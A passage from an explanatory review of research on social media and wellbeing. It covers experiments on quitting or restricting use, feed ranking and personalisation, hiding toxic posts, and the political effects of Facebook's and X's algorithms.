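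| Surveys at one point in time | British 14-year-old girls with over five hours' daily use were 2.65 times as likely to have depressive symptoms as those with under one hour | Depressed girls may scroll more |
| Surveys that follow people over time | Among 6,595 American adolescents, heavy use predicted later symptoms | A third factor may cause both |
| Experiments in cutting down | Depression falls by about 0.19 SD on average | Participants were adults and students |
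| Natural experiments | Mental health worsened as fast broadband spread in Germany, Italy, Spain and the US | Broadband brings much besides social media |

Haidt and Rausch argue that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents today, and that its spread in the early 2010s substantially caused the rise in adolescent mental illness that followed in many Western countries. They concede that the second claim is harder to prove. For the first, they ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, where the more probable side wins, because wrongly delaying a teenager's first account would do much less harm than wrongly declaring social media safe.

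The case that social media causes harm is strongest for direct harms such as blackmail over sexual images and unwanted advances. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. These experiences are bad even if they don't affect average depression scores.

The fourth and fifth lines of evidence are much weaker. Allcott and colleagues applied the standard non-experimental methods to their own participants, comparing different people and following the same people over time. The estimates were unpredictably higher or lower than the experimental result, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Researchers also dispute the size of the correlation. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, find only a weak link with time spent, and Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing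 Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, calls the predictive value "basically zero" once researchers account for personality, family and school. Haidt and Rausch reply that broad averages dilute the effect. In a review of 226 studies, the correlation between social media use and a mixed measure of wellbeing was 0.01, but it was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. A correlation of 0.18 still accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people.

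Haidt and Rausch also argue that a small average shift can affect many people. They start from a pooled effect of 0.22 SD and a wellbeing questionnaire with a mean of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD would reduce that to 5.0%, a drop of about a third. The estimate holds only if everyone gains equally and if results from short trials, mostly of young women, apply to the whole population. With the 0.06 SD effect from the 2020 Facebook experiment, the same calculation gives a drop of about a tenth.

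Differences between countries are a bigger problem for the claim that social media has lowered young people's wellbeing over time. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people under 25 are happier than they were in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their life satisfaction has fallen by an average of 0.86 points on a ten-point scale. Yet young people use social media in similar ways and amounts across the world, and Latin America combines heavy use with high youth wellbeing. The link between use and unhappiness is stronger in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, though not by enough to explain the falls there. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school is four times the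 gap between light and heavy social media users.

Another chapter suggests that experts disagree without addressing each other's evidence because they draw on different research. It compares three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and finds that less than 1% of their sources overlap. The *World Happiness Report* editors conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation for young people's falling wellbeing in some countries, but certainly not all of it. That seems a fair judgement on incomplete evidence, though the experiments alone would not establish it.

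### Ferguson's average and the replies

Researchers have long disagreed about whether cutting down on social media improves mental health. Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives more precise studies more influence. The average benefit of using less social media was 0.088 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because that range includes zero, he concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting down helps.

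Haidt and Rausch replied on their site, After Babel, with *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, which alleges errors in effect sizes, sample sizes and the choice of studies. Their main objection is that Ferguson averaged studies that tested different things. Seven of the 27 did not reduce anyone's use, and some of those had people look at social media for a few minutes. Other studies reduced use for only about a day, during which heavy users might feel irritable from withdrawal. *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) excluded the seven studies and grouped the rest by the length of the break. Breaks shorter than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD, and longer ones improved it by 0.156 SD.

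Jané criticised both analyses. Ferguson had treated his average as a single true effect, although the model put 95% of true effects between −0.41 and 0.59 SD. Haidt and Rausch had grouped the studies after seeing the results, and had averaged them without giving precise studies more weight. When weighted by precision, the benefit in their multi-week group was 0.177 SD, and the confidence interval just included zero. Jané then measured study length in weeks and found no linear relationship with benefit. Thrul and colleagues found a curved relationship, with the benefit peaking at around three weeks. Both findings can be right, but only one study in Jané's list, of 121 people, lasted longer than four weeks, so very little evidence supports the downward half of the curve.

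Larger meta-analyses now suggest that restricting social media use has a small benefit. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and found an improvement of 0.17 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.27. Haidt and Rausch cite this as some of the most rigorous evidence for their side, while Burnell and colleagues call it "only weak support" for restricting use. Burnell and colleagues also found no consistent effect of how long the restriction lasted. A 2026 preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, covers 35 studies and found a benefit of 0.22 SD for depression and 0.19 SD for anxiety, again with large differences between studies.

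People in these trials know which group they are in and usually know what the researchers hope to find, so some of the benefit may come from expectation. Poor compliance can have the opposite effect, making a real benefit harder to detect. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports four new experiments in which researchers told more than 870 young adults either to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day or to carry on as usual. The limits did not improve mental health, but the vast majority of those given a limit exceeded it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that telling people to cut down does not help, but weaker evidence about the effect of actually cutting down.

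### The collective trap

All these experiments change a few people's use while their friends keep using the platforms. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked college students how much they would want to be paid to give up an app, alone or with others. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok alone for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the offer was for most other students on campus to give up the app too, students were on average willing to pay for it to happen. Some 58% preferred a world without Instagram, and 57% preferred one without TikTok. Among each app's active users, the shares were over half for Instagram and a third for TikTok.

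These answers are consistent if being the only one without the app is worse than having it. Take an invented student's wellbeing on a ten-point scale:

| Situation | Wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app, including the student | 6 |
| The student quits alone | 5 |
| Everyone quits | 7 |

A student who quits alone loses a point, so every student stays. They all remain at 6, when they could have had 7 by quitting together. An economist who looks only at what individuals would pay to keep the app will conclude that it makes them better off.

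A deactivation experiment compares people who stay on a platform with people who quit while most others stay, so it doesn't test what would happen if everyone left. It also misses any harm that falls on users and non-users alike, such as a coarser public debate. If teenagers meet less often because their social life has moved online, a girl without an account has fewer people to meet too. However, the effect of everyone leaving might not be better than the experiments suggest. Someone who quits alone can still hear news and invitations from friends who stayed, and would lose that source if they all left.

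The students' preferences don't measure mental health either, since they may want TikTok gone because it wastes their time. How much people want to be paid to give up a platform can also differ from how it affects their mood. Cass Sunstein's chapter in the *World Happiness Report* describes people who were happier during a month without Facebook but still demanded a significant sum to stay off it for another.

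Testing the third row means restricting whole groups of friends together. In a British government pilot with 309 families, teenagers spent a month with a time limit, a night curfew or no social apps (DSIT, *Social media restriction pilots*, 2026). Many reported better sleep and mood but felt cut off from friends, especially if they relied on Snapchat, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. A larger trial in Bradford will assign entire school year groups either to a daily allowance and a night curfew or to no change (Bradford Institute for Health Research, *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial*). It aims to include 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 and start in autumn 2026, according to Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial*. Most of a pupil's classmates would then be under the same limits, but friends in other years and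 other schools would not.

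## Whether the ranking itself affects mental health

Quitting a platform removes its ranking, but also everything else about using it, including friends' news and the habit of checking. The deactivation experiments therefore cannot show how much of the small benefit of quitting came from removing the ranking.

Comparing platforms doesn't help much either. The Guardian's *Instagram worse for mental health than WhatsApp, global study finds* (2026) reports the *World Happiness Report*'s conclusion that apps that encourage algorithm-driven scrolling, such as Instagram and TikTok, are worse for mental health than apps that put social connection first, such as Facebook and WhatsApp. But Facebook also ranks its feed by predicted engagement, and the four apps have different users and formats. To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers have to change how a platform picks posts while people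 keep using it, or study a case where the platform made such a change itself.

### Three routes from ranking to distress

Ranking could harm people by keeping them on an app for longer, leaving less time for sleep or friends. In Kalra's experiment in India, users who got random posts used the platform 35% less, which suggests that ranking does prolong use. If the lost time causes the harm, a ranking change that shortens use should improve mental health, most of all for the people whose use falls most. The gain is probably tiny for the average adult. Leaving Facebook improved mood by 0.06 SD, so if harm rises in proportion to time, cutting use by a third would improve mood by about 0.02 SD. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 80,000 participants to detect that reliably.

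Ranking could also harm people through what it shows them, regardless of how much time they spend on the app. An hour of posts showing enviable bodies or angry strangers may be worse for them than an hour of recipes. To test this, researchers need to change what the feed shows and see whether mood changes even when time on the app does not.

Ranking may also be dangerous for a few people and harmless for most. If someone lingers on videos about self-harm, a system that learns from behaviour may show them many more. Harm to so few people would hardly change the average effect across all users. Researchers can use dummy accounts to test whether a feed concentrates distressing material on users who linger over it, but they need real people to test whether the material worsens those users' mental health. No ethics board would approve sending self-harm videos to depressed teenagers, so researchers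 would have to remove such videos from some users' feeds and compare those users with others whose feeds were unchanged.

### Instagram's switch in 2016

In 2016 Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one. *The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) compares people who had an Instagram account with people who had accounts on other platforms, before and after the switch. The data come from LISS, a Dutch survey of the same people each year.

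This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's. In an invented example, Instagram users' mental health score falls from 70 to 66 while the comparison group's falls from 72 to 71. The method attributes the extra three-point drop to the ranked feed. The groups can start at different levels but, as in the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, the estimate is valid only if their scores would have changed by the same amount without the ranked feed.

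Mandile found that the ranked feed worsened teenagers' mental health. Mandile's evidence suggests that the harm came through content, because the ranking favoured posts that led users to compare themselves with others and feel worse about themselves. Falling stigma or a greater readiness to report problems does not seem to explain the result.

The assumption of equal change is hard to satisfy. Adolescent mental health was already getting worse in many countries, for disputed reasons. If it was worsening faster among the kind of teenager who joins Instagram, the estimated effect of the ranked feed would include a decline that would have happened anyway. Instagram also launched Stories, its disappearing posts, in August 2016, and it is hard to separate the effects of two changes made in the same year with a before-and-after comparison. The estimate could also be too small, because Twitter introduced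 its own ranked feed in 2016 and some of the comparison group may have had a similar change.

### Turning personalisation off

Short-video apps are the best place to look for an effect of ranking, because it determines nearly everything the user sees. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, a field experiment on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, paid some participants to do without the personalised feed for four weeks and others to stop using the app. It reports that people who gave up personalisation used Douyin significantly less afterwards, when they were free to return to the normal feed. They also felt more efficient at work or study and had a lower opinion of the app. None of the main findings about this group concerns mental health. The people who gave up Douyin entirely showed no significant change in use afterwards and reported worse mental health than the control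 group.

Participants in a June 2022 experiment on Douyin turned the algorithm off by logging out of their accounts, according to the experiment's registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022). Logging out also separates people from the accounts they follow and from their friends' messages, so it changes more than the ranking. But it is easy to check. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, the plan by Gao, Gao and colleagues for a later run that began in December 2024, describes a program that checks eight times a day whether each account has been online. Participants earn 10 yuan for each week they comply.

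The later plan also includes a question about whether Douyin's recommendations got worse after the first month. After four weeks without new data, the app may serve a poorer feed, and people may use it less for that reason alone. The earlier results count against this explanation, because participants who stopped using Douyin also left their accounts idle for four weeks, and their use did not change afterwards. Watching an unpersonalised feed for a month may weaken the habit more than abstaining does.

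The lower mental health of the people who quit is harder to explain, because it conflicts with the Facebook deactivation results and with *Flick, Click, and Sick*, a study of Chinese survey data from 2010 to 2022. The study used earlier 4G coverage and mobile internet use to predict who would watch more short videos once Douyin launched. It found that greater exposure worsened mental health by about 80% as much as losing a job does. Both results could be right, because quitting alone may feel worse than staying, as in the collective trap, even if years of short videos have harmed the population as a whole. Neither result isolates the effect of the ranking, though.

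The European Union's Digital Services Act allows a cleaner test because it requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a conference talk, described a trial of 700 TikTok users in which one group turned personalisation off for two weeks and the other carried on as normal. Gugushvili gives results for 612 participants in what appears to be the same trial. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use (roughly, use that people struggle to control) but had no measurable effect on mental health or affective polarisation.

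The trial was too small to settle the question. With 612 people split evenly, it could reliably detect a difference no smaller than about 0.23 SD, or perhaps 0.16 SD after adjusting for how participants felt beforehand. It would probably have missed an improvement as large as the one from quitting Facebook. Personalisation may also have benefits that offset some of its harms. In a survey of 500 Americans that accompanied the trial, people who found TikTok more responsive to them reported better moods, although people in a good mood may enjoy the app more.

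Makarin and Mandile (2025) conclude in their policy article *Social Media and Mental Health* that causal research consistently shows social media to be harmful for mental health. They list disabling addictive features among the possible remedies, but advise caution because people get a lot of value from these platforms and addiction explains only part of that. "Consistently" is too strong even for quitting, given the Douyin result, and there is even less evidence on ranking. The two personalisation trials suggest that a less personal feed loosens the app's hold on people, but it is unknown whether they then feel better.

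### What TikTok recommends to people in distress

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested whether TikTok's main feed concentrates distressing material. Software ran 30 new accounts for the first seven days of January 2026. On the first day, half searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for help, with phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day in the main feed.

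The accounts also differed in how they watched. A language model judged from the captions and images whether each video concerned mental health. Some accounts watched the mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the rest, some did the reverse, and some watched everything for about seven seconds. None of them liked or followed anything, so TikTok had little information about their interests except their searches and viewing time.

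Viewing time affected the amount of mental health content in the feed far more than searches did. For accounts that lingered on this content, it made up about 45% of the daily feed, or 18 videos in 40, whichever phrases they had searched for. The share was 11 to 13% for accounts that skipped it and 16 to 20% for those that watched everything equally. For both of these groups, the share dropped sharply on the second day and then stayed roughly level.

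Among the accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more potentially supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while the reverse was true for those whose searches expressed distress. But every group kept receiving potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm. Skipping mental health videos reduced how many appeared but did not make the remaining ones safer.

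The "potentially harmful" label covers a wide range of videos. The largest categories were self-diagnosis, where viewers may conclude from a video that they have a disorder, and "toxic positivity", relentless cheerfulness that dismisses real distress. Videos on suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common. The labels are also unreliable. Jamie and colleagues compared the model's labels for 100 videos with a human's, and the model's F1 score for harmful content, which combines false alarms and misses, was 64.5%. If false alarms and misses were equally common, about a third of the videos it labelled harmful were not, and it missed about a third of those that were. These errors are a bigger problem for estimating how much harmful material there was than for comparing groups.

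Jamie and colleagues infer that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. Their design cannot establish this, because all 30 accounts searched for mental health topics. An account that never searched for them might also see several mental health videos a day, since the study's definition of such videos included coping strategies and general psychological wellbeing.

An older audit, a 2023 investigation by Amnesty International, did include that comparison. It is quoted in *Effects of Digital Design Features*, a running literature review by Haidt, Rausch and Lebwohl. Amnesty used automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were both related to mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the volume shown to accounts without that interest.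 Amnesty and Jamie's team defined harm differently, so the two audits cannot show whether TikTok has improved since.

Together, the audits are good evidence that TikTok's ranking concentrates this material on people who linger over it. They can't show how it affects those people, because they used dummy accounts rather than real users. University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* describes research with 27 British adolescents and their own feeds, which raised similar concerns about repeated exposure. Interviews of this kind can suggest how harm might happen, but not how often it does. Some of the videos may also help, since people with a mental illness often find support on social media that they can't get elsewhere. A platform that hid the whole topic would remove that support too.

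### Hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

Engagement ranking promotes hostile posts, at least on Twitter, so removing them seems likely to make a feed healthier. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in a trial published in July 2026, using a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension did not change the platforms' ranking.

The team recruited American adults through social media adverts and an online survey panel, telling them only that they would be paid and might improve their social media experience. One wave ran during the 2024 election campaign and the other between May and September 2025. For a randomly chosen 60% of participants, the extension hid every post or comment with a toxicity score above 0.33, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap. For half of this group, it also hid posts that a second classifier rated as dehumanising,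 which made no detectable difference.

The remaining 40% formed two control groups. One saw everything, and the extension hid a similar amount of content at random for the other. Without the random-hiding group, a bad result might only mean that people dislike losing posts, whatever is in them.

At the start and after six weeks, participants filled in two questionnaires that clinicians use to screen for anxiety and depression, with questions such as how often in the past two weeks they had felt nervous, slept badly or felt like a failure. The main analysis covers the 664 people who completed the six-week survey and had used the extension. The filter removed nearly all toxic items, which made up 0.05% of what the treated participants saw, against 7.75% for the controls.

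| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| All symptoms | +0.15 SD |
| Anxiety | +0.13 SD (0.7 points on a 21-point scale) |
| Depression | +0.16 SD (1.0 point on a 27-point scale) |
| Share with at least moderate symptoms of either | +12.1 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34 SD |
| All symptoms, compared only with random hiding | +0.20 SD |
| All symptoms, random hiding compared with no hiding | −0.08 SD (not significant) |
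| All symptoms after twelve weeks | +0.13 SD (less precise) |

Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms by about 0.15 SD relative to the control groups (standard error 0.05 SD, 95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compare this with a trial in which four weeks of a mindfulness app improved symptoms by 0.46 SD, an effect about three times as large in the opposite direction.

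The rise in people with at least moderate symptoms looks surprisingly large. About 31% were over one of the two cut-offs at the start. If scores followed a bell curve and everyone got worse by 0.15 SD, that share would rise by only five or six percentage points. This check is rough because real symptom scores are skewed, but it suggests that some people got much worse or that chance inflated the figure.

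The design addresses several objections. Hiding posts at random did not worsen symptoms, so losing posts does not in itself explain the effect. Treated participants were no more likely than controls to say that their social media experience had changed, so expectation is unlikely to explain it either. The effect was similar in both waves, which suggests it was not peculiar to election season. The survey also measured four main political outcomes for a separate study, and the mental health result remains significant after correcting for tests of all five outcomes.

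### Why might toxic posts keep people company?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed social connection along with the hostility. Readers still learn from a friend's furious post what people in their circle care about and are arguing over. Several results fit this explanation. Loneliness rose more than anything else the team measured, and the worsening was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary acquaintances than by public figures and organisations. It was also larger for people who mostly used Facebook (0.17 SD) or X (0.21 SD) than for those who mostly used Reddit (0.01 SD), where discussion is organised by topic and people rarely know each other.

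Politics may have contributed to the effect, which was 0.19 SD for Democrats and 0.16 SD for Republicans, but 0.03 SD for independents. On X, 44% of the toxic political posts served to partisans favoured their own party, 15% favoured the other party, and the rest were unclear. The filter therefore hid about three times as many toxic posts favouring a partisan's own party as posts favouring the other.

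This explanation is reasonable but has much less evidence behind it than the main result. The team added the loneliness questions late, so only the second wave answered them both at the start and after six weeks, giving 342 responses from about 171 people. Including the first wave's later answers reduces the effect to 0.21 SD. Fear of missing out did not rise, which counts slightly against the idea that people felt cut off from the conversation. The team also did not randomly assign participants to have more friends in their feeds or stronger party loyalties, so those comparisons may reflect other differences between people.

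The team also considered whether toxic posts let readers feel like better people than the posters. Participants' opinion of themselves relative to others did fall, by 0.19 SD, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

### How far the result reaches

The extension ran only in desktop browsers. Participants did about 61% of their Facebook browsing on a computer, compared with an estimated 35 to 40% among users generally, and their average age was 41. The trial therefore provides little evidence about teenagers, phone use, Instagram or TikTok. Participants could still see toxic posts on their phones, though they did not report moving their use there. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, fewer than half were included in the main analysis. The treated and control groups dropped out at similar rates, which makes a biased comparison between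 them less likely, but those who stayed may not respond as other people would.

The trial also measured only the effect on people whose feeds showed fewer toxic posts. It could not measure the benefit to someone who would otherwise receive abuse, or any reduction in offline violence. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not argue against moderation, but suggest that platforms put warnings on toxic posts, let users set their own thresholds, or treat acquaintances' posts more leniently than those of public figures. They have not tested whether any of these changes would avoid the harm.

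Other changes to feeds have mostly not affected wellbeing. An experiment that assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed found no effect, and neither did the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested several re-ranked feeds. The 2022 experiment in which some of the same researchers hid toxic posts also found no effect.

The results may differ because the interventions were different. A re-ranked feed moves a friend's angry post further down, where the reader may still find it, while the 2026 filter removed nearly all such posts for six weeks. Clinical questionnaires may also measure changes that a general question about life satisfaction misses. The simplest possibility is that the true effect is smaller than 0.15 SD, since an estimate from a few hundred people has to be fairly large to reach significance. The 2026 trial is good evidence that hiding toxic posts does not improve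 the mental health of adults like its participants, because even the favourable end of its confidence interval is a slight worsening. A second trial would be needed to establish that hiding them does harm.

This does not show that the ranking is harmless, even for adults. The classifier looked for rudeness and hostility in text, so it would have missed a photograph of a perfect body or an enviable holiday, the kind of content that causes harm according to Mandile's social comparison explanation. Nobody has yet tested an extension that hides the posts that invite comparison and leaves the insults in place.

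## Whether feed algorithms change political attitudes

Experiments on feeds have shifted some political attitudes but not others, so it matters which attitude a study measures. Affective polarisation concerns how people feel about the two sides. Issue opinions are views on particular questions, such as immigration or the war in Ukraine, and issue polarisation is the distance between the two sides' answers. Partisanship is which party a person identifies with, and how strongly. A Democrat who starts ranking crime above healthcare has changed an issue opinion, but may still vote Democrat and dislike Republicans as much as before.

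### How a feed could polarise people

According to the echo chamber theory, people engage with posts they agree with, the ranking shows them more of the same, and they stop meeting counterarguments. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured how one-sided the feeds of active adult US Facebook users were in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those that leaned the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. These figures include everything the sources posted, even holiday photos, and most of it was not about politics, since political posts and news each made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

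A feed could also polarise people by showing them mostly the angriest posts, even if it includes plenty from both sides. Milli and colleagues found some evidence for this on Twitter, where the political tweets that the ranking picked made readers feel worse about the other side.

Finally, a feed could mislead people about what others think. If it ranks the most extreme posts from each camp highest, readers will overestimate how extreme their typical opponent is, and may dislike opponents for views that few of them hold.

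These theories have different practical implications. Replacing like-minded posts with posts from the other side should help people in an echo chamber, but could make matters worse if the replacements are the other side's most insulting posts.

### A loop between ranking and sharing

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, built a mathematical model of how ranking and user behaviour can reinforce each other. Readers want to know some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. The truth is a point on a line. Each reader starts with a hunch and each article makes a claim, and both are scattered around the truth in a bell curve, so most readers and most articles are moderate. Readers then arrive one at a time:

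1. The reader sees the articles in order of popularity. The headlines reveal which side each article is on, but not how extreme it is.
2. The reader clicks on one. Most readers favour their own side, and everyone favours the top of the list.
3. After reading the article, the reader may "highlight" it by liking or sharing it, but only if its claim is close to their own view. Readers with extreme views are more likely to highlight.
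4. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η, a weight that the platform chooses. The next reader sees the updated order.

In the simplest version, the probability that a reader is one who highlights articles is 1 − e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance of their view from the middle in standard deviations (SDs). This gives 12% at half an SD, 39% at one SD and 86% at two. Moderates are numerous but rarely highlight anything, so most highlights go to articles some distance from the middle on either side. When η is high, those articles move up the list, and later readers click on them because they are near the top.

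Germano and colleagues show that, in the long run, clicks on articles making claim y are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common such articles are, and μ(y) is how many highlights each would attract if readers ignored the order. The table applies this to the simplest version of the model and gives the expected clicks per article, relative to an article that states the truth.

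| Weight on a highlight (η) | States the truth | 1 SD from the truth | 2 SDs from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The most extreme articles gain less than those one SD out because few readers hold such extreme views. In simulations by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8, and that between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. Engagement also rose, so a platform seeking engagement will choose a high η. Readers who clicked on the other side's articles also saw more extreme ones, which matches the sociologist Chris Bail's description of social media as a "prism" that distorts how people see each other.

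These results depend on the assumption that people with extreme views share more. That seems true of politics, since an earlier study of 10 million American Facebook users found that shares of political and other serious news clustered at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. A larger limitation is that "polarisation" in the model means a difference in what people read, based on the assumption that reading changes their minds.

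Germano and colleagues studied attitudes around Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", which gave shares and reactions more weight and so in effect raised η. They used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information with people who did not. After the switch, the online group became more likely to report extreme positions and showed more affective polarisation. Like Mandile's study of Instagram, this comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the switch. But both countries held national elections in 2018, which might have affected people who follow politics online differently from people who watch it on television.

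### Chronological and less like-minded feeds in 2020

Random assignment avoids that problem. For three months around the presidential election, the collaboration between academics and Meta that ran the 2020 deactivation experiment also changed the feeds of people who stayed on the platforms. In a trial led by the political scientist Andrew Guess, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users got either the normal ranked feed or a chronological one, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Nyhan and colleagues ran a second trial with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook kept its ranking but placed all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning lower in the feed.

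| On Facebook | Normal ranked feed | Chronological feed | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of feed from opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Uncivil posts | (baseline) | down by almost half | down by about a tenth |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | (baseline) | up by more than two-thirds | down by over a quarter |
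| Time on Facebook | (baseline) | down substantially | no significant change |
| Affective polarisation | (baseline) | no detectable change | no detectable change |

People with the chronological feed also liked, commented and shared less. Those on Instagram spent some of the lost time on rival apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) puts the increase in time spent at 36% for TikTok (2.19 hours over the whole study) and 20% for YouTube (5.63 hours). A platform that dropped its ranking while competitors kept theirs would therefore lose some of its users' time to them. The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

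The trial that reduced like-minded sources is the more precise test of the echo chamber theory. The treated group saw 92 like-minded posts on a typical day instead of 143. They engaged more readily with the ones that remained, and less readily with posts from the other side. None of eight attitude measures changed significantly, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to detect a change of about 0.02 SD in affective polarisation, which is half a degree on the feeling thermometer if the SD is 25 degrees. Nyhan and colleagues also tested 272 effects within subgroups, such as people with strong views or very one-sided feeds, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

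This is strong evidence that cutting like-minded content by a third for three months does not soften adults' political attitudes. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of cutting hostile content, because uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. The chronological feed cut incivility far more, but it also showed people more politics and more untrustworthy sources. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Guess said that so many simultaneous changes made the net effect hard to predict. Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down X's feed, and this shifted the gap on the thermometer by about two degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that the gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees across several kinds of changed feed, not all of which targeted hostility.

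The researchers offered other explanations for the lack of change. Most people get only a small part of their information from Facebook, little of what they see there is political, and few people change their minds in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, Nyhan's team reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. Increasing it might polarise people even though reducing it did not make them less polarised. Three months is also short compared with the decade or more that many participants had spent on the platform.

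Meta's public interpretation of the results was more favourable to the company. Talia Stroud, who co-led the academic side, responded that the papers did not support all of Meta's statements, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*.

### Did emergency measures spoil the comparison?

Facebook's ranked feed was not in its normal state during these trials. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more heavily, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news articles over the surrounding year, and found that the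 share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021.

That undermines one of the trial's main findings, that Facebook's ranking protected people from untrustworthy sources. Guess's team found that content from these sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed. If emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the trial, the gap without them would be about 22%. The correction is probably smaller, because the measures began nearly halfway through the trial and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

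In their reply, Guess and his co-authors agreed that their results apply only to the ranking Facebook was using at the time. They said the original paper had acknowledged this, and they stood by its overall conclusions. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the measures.

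The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less. Even with the measures in place, the chronological feed contained far fewer uncivil posts and fewer like-minded ones than the ranked one, yet people's feelings about the other party did not change. But if the measures worked as intended, the trial compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of the ranked one. Outsiders cannot work out how mild, because the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are not public. Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers have to register their plans in advance, while platforms can change their algorithms during an experiment without telling anyone.

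### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess's trial removed ranking from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested adding it for people who didn't, without the platform's help. X lets users choose between a ranked feed ("For You") and a chronological one ("Following"). In July 2023 the team recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they normally used, and paid them a few dollars to use one chosen at random for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. These groups formed two separate experiments, in each of which some people switched feeds and the rest kept the one they had.

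| Effect, in SDs | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All issue opinions combined (higher = more conservative) | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
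| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.
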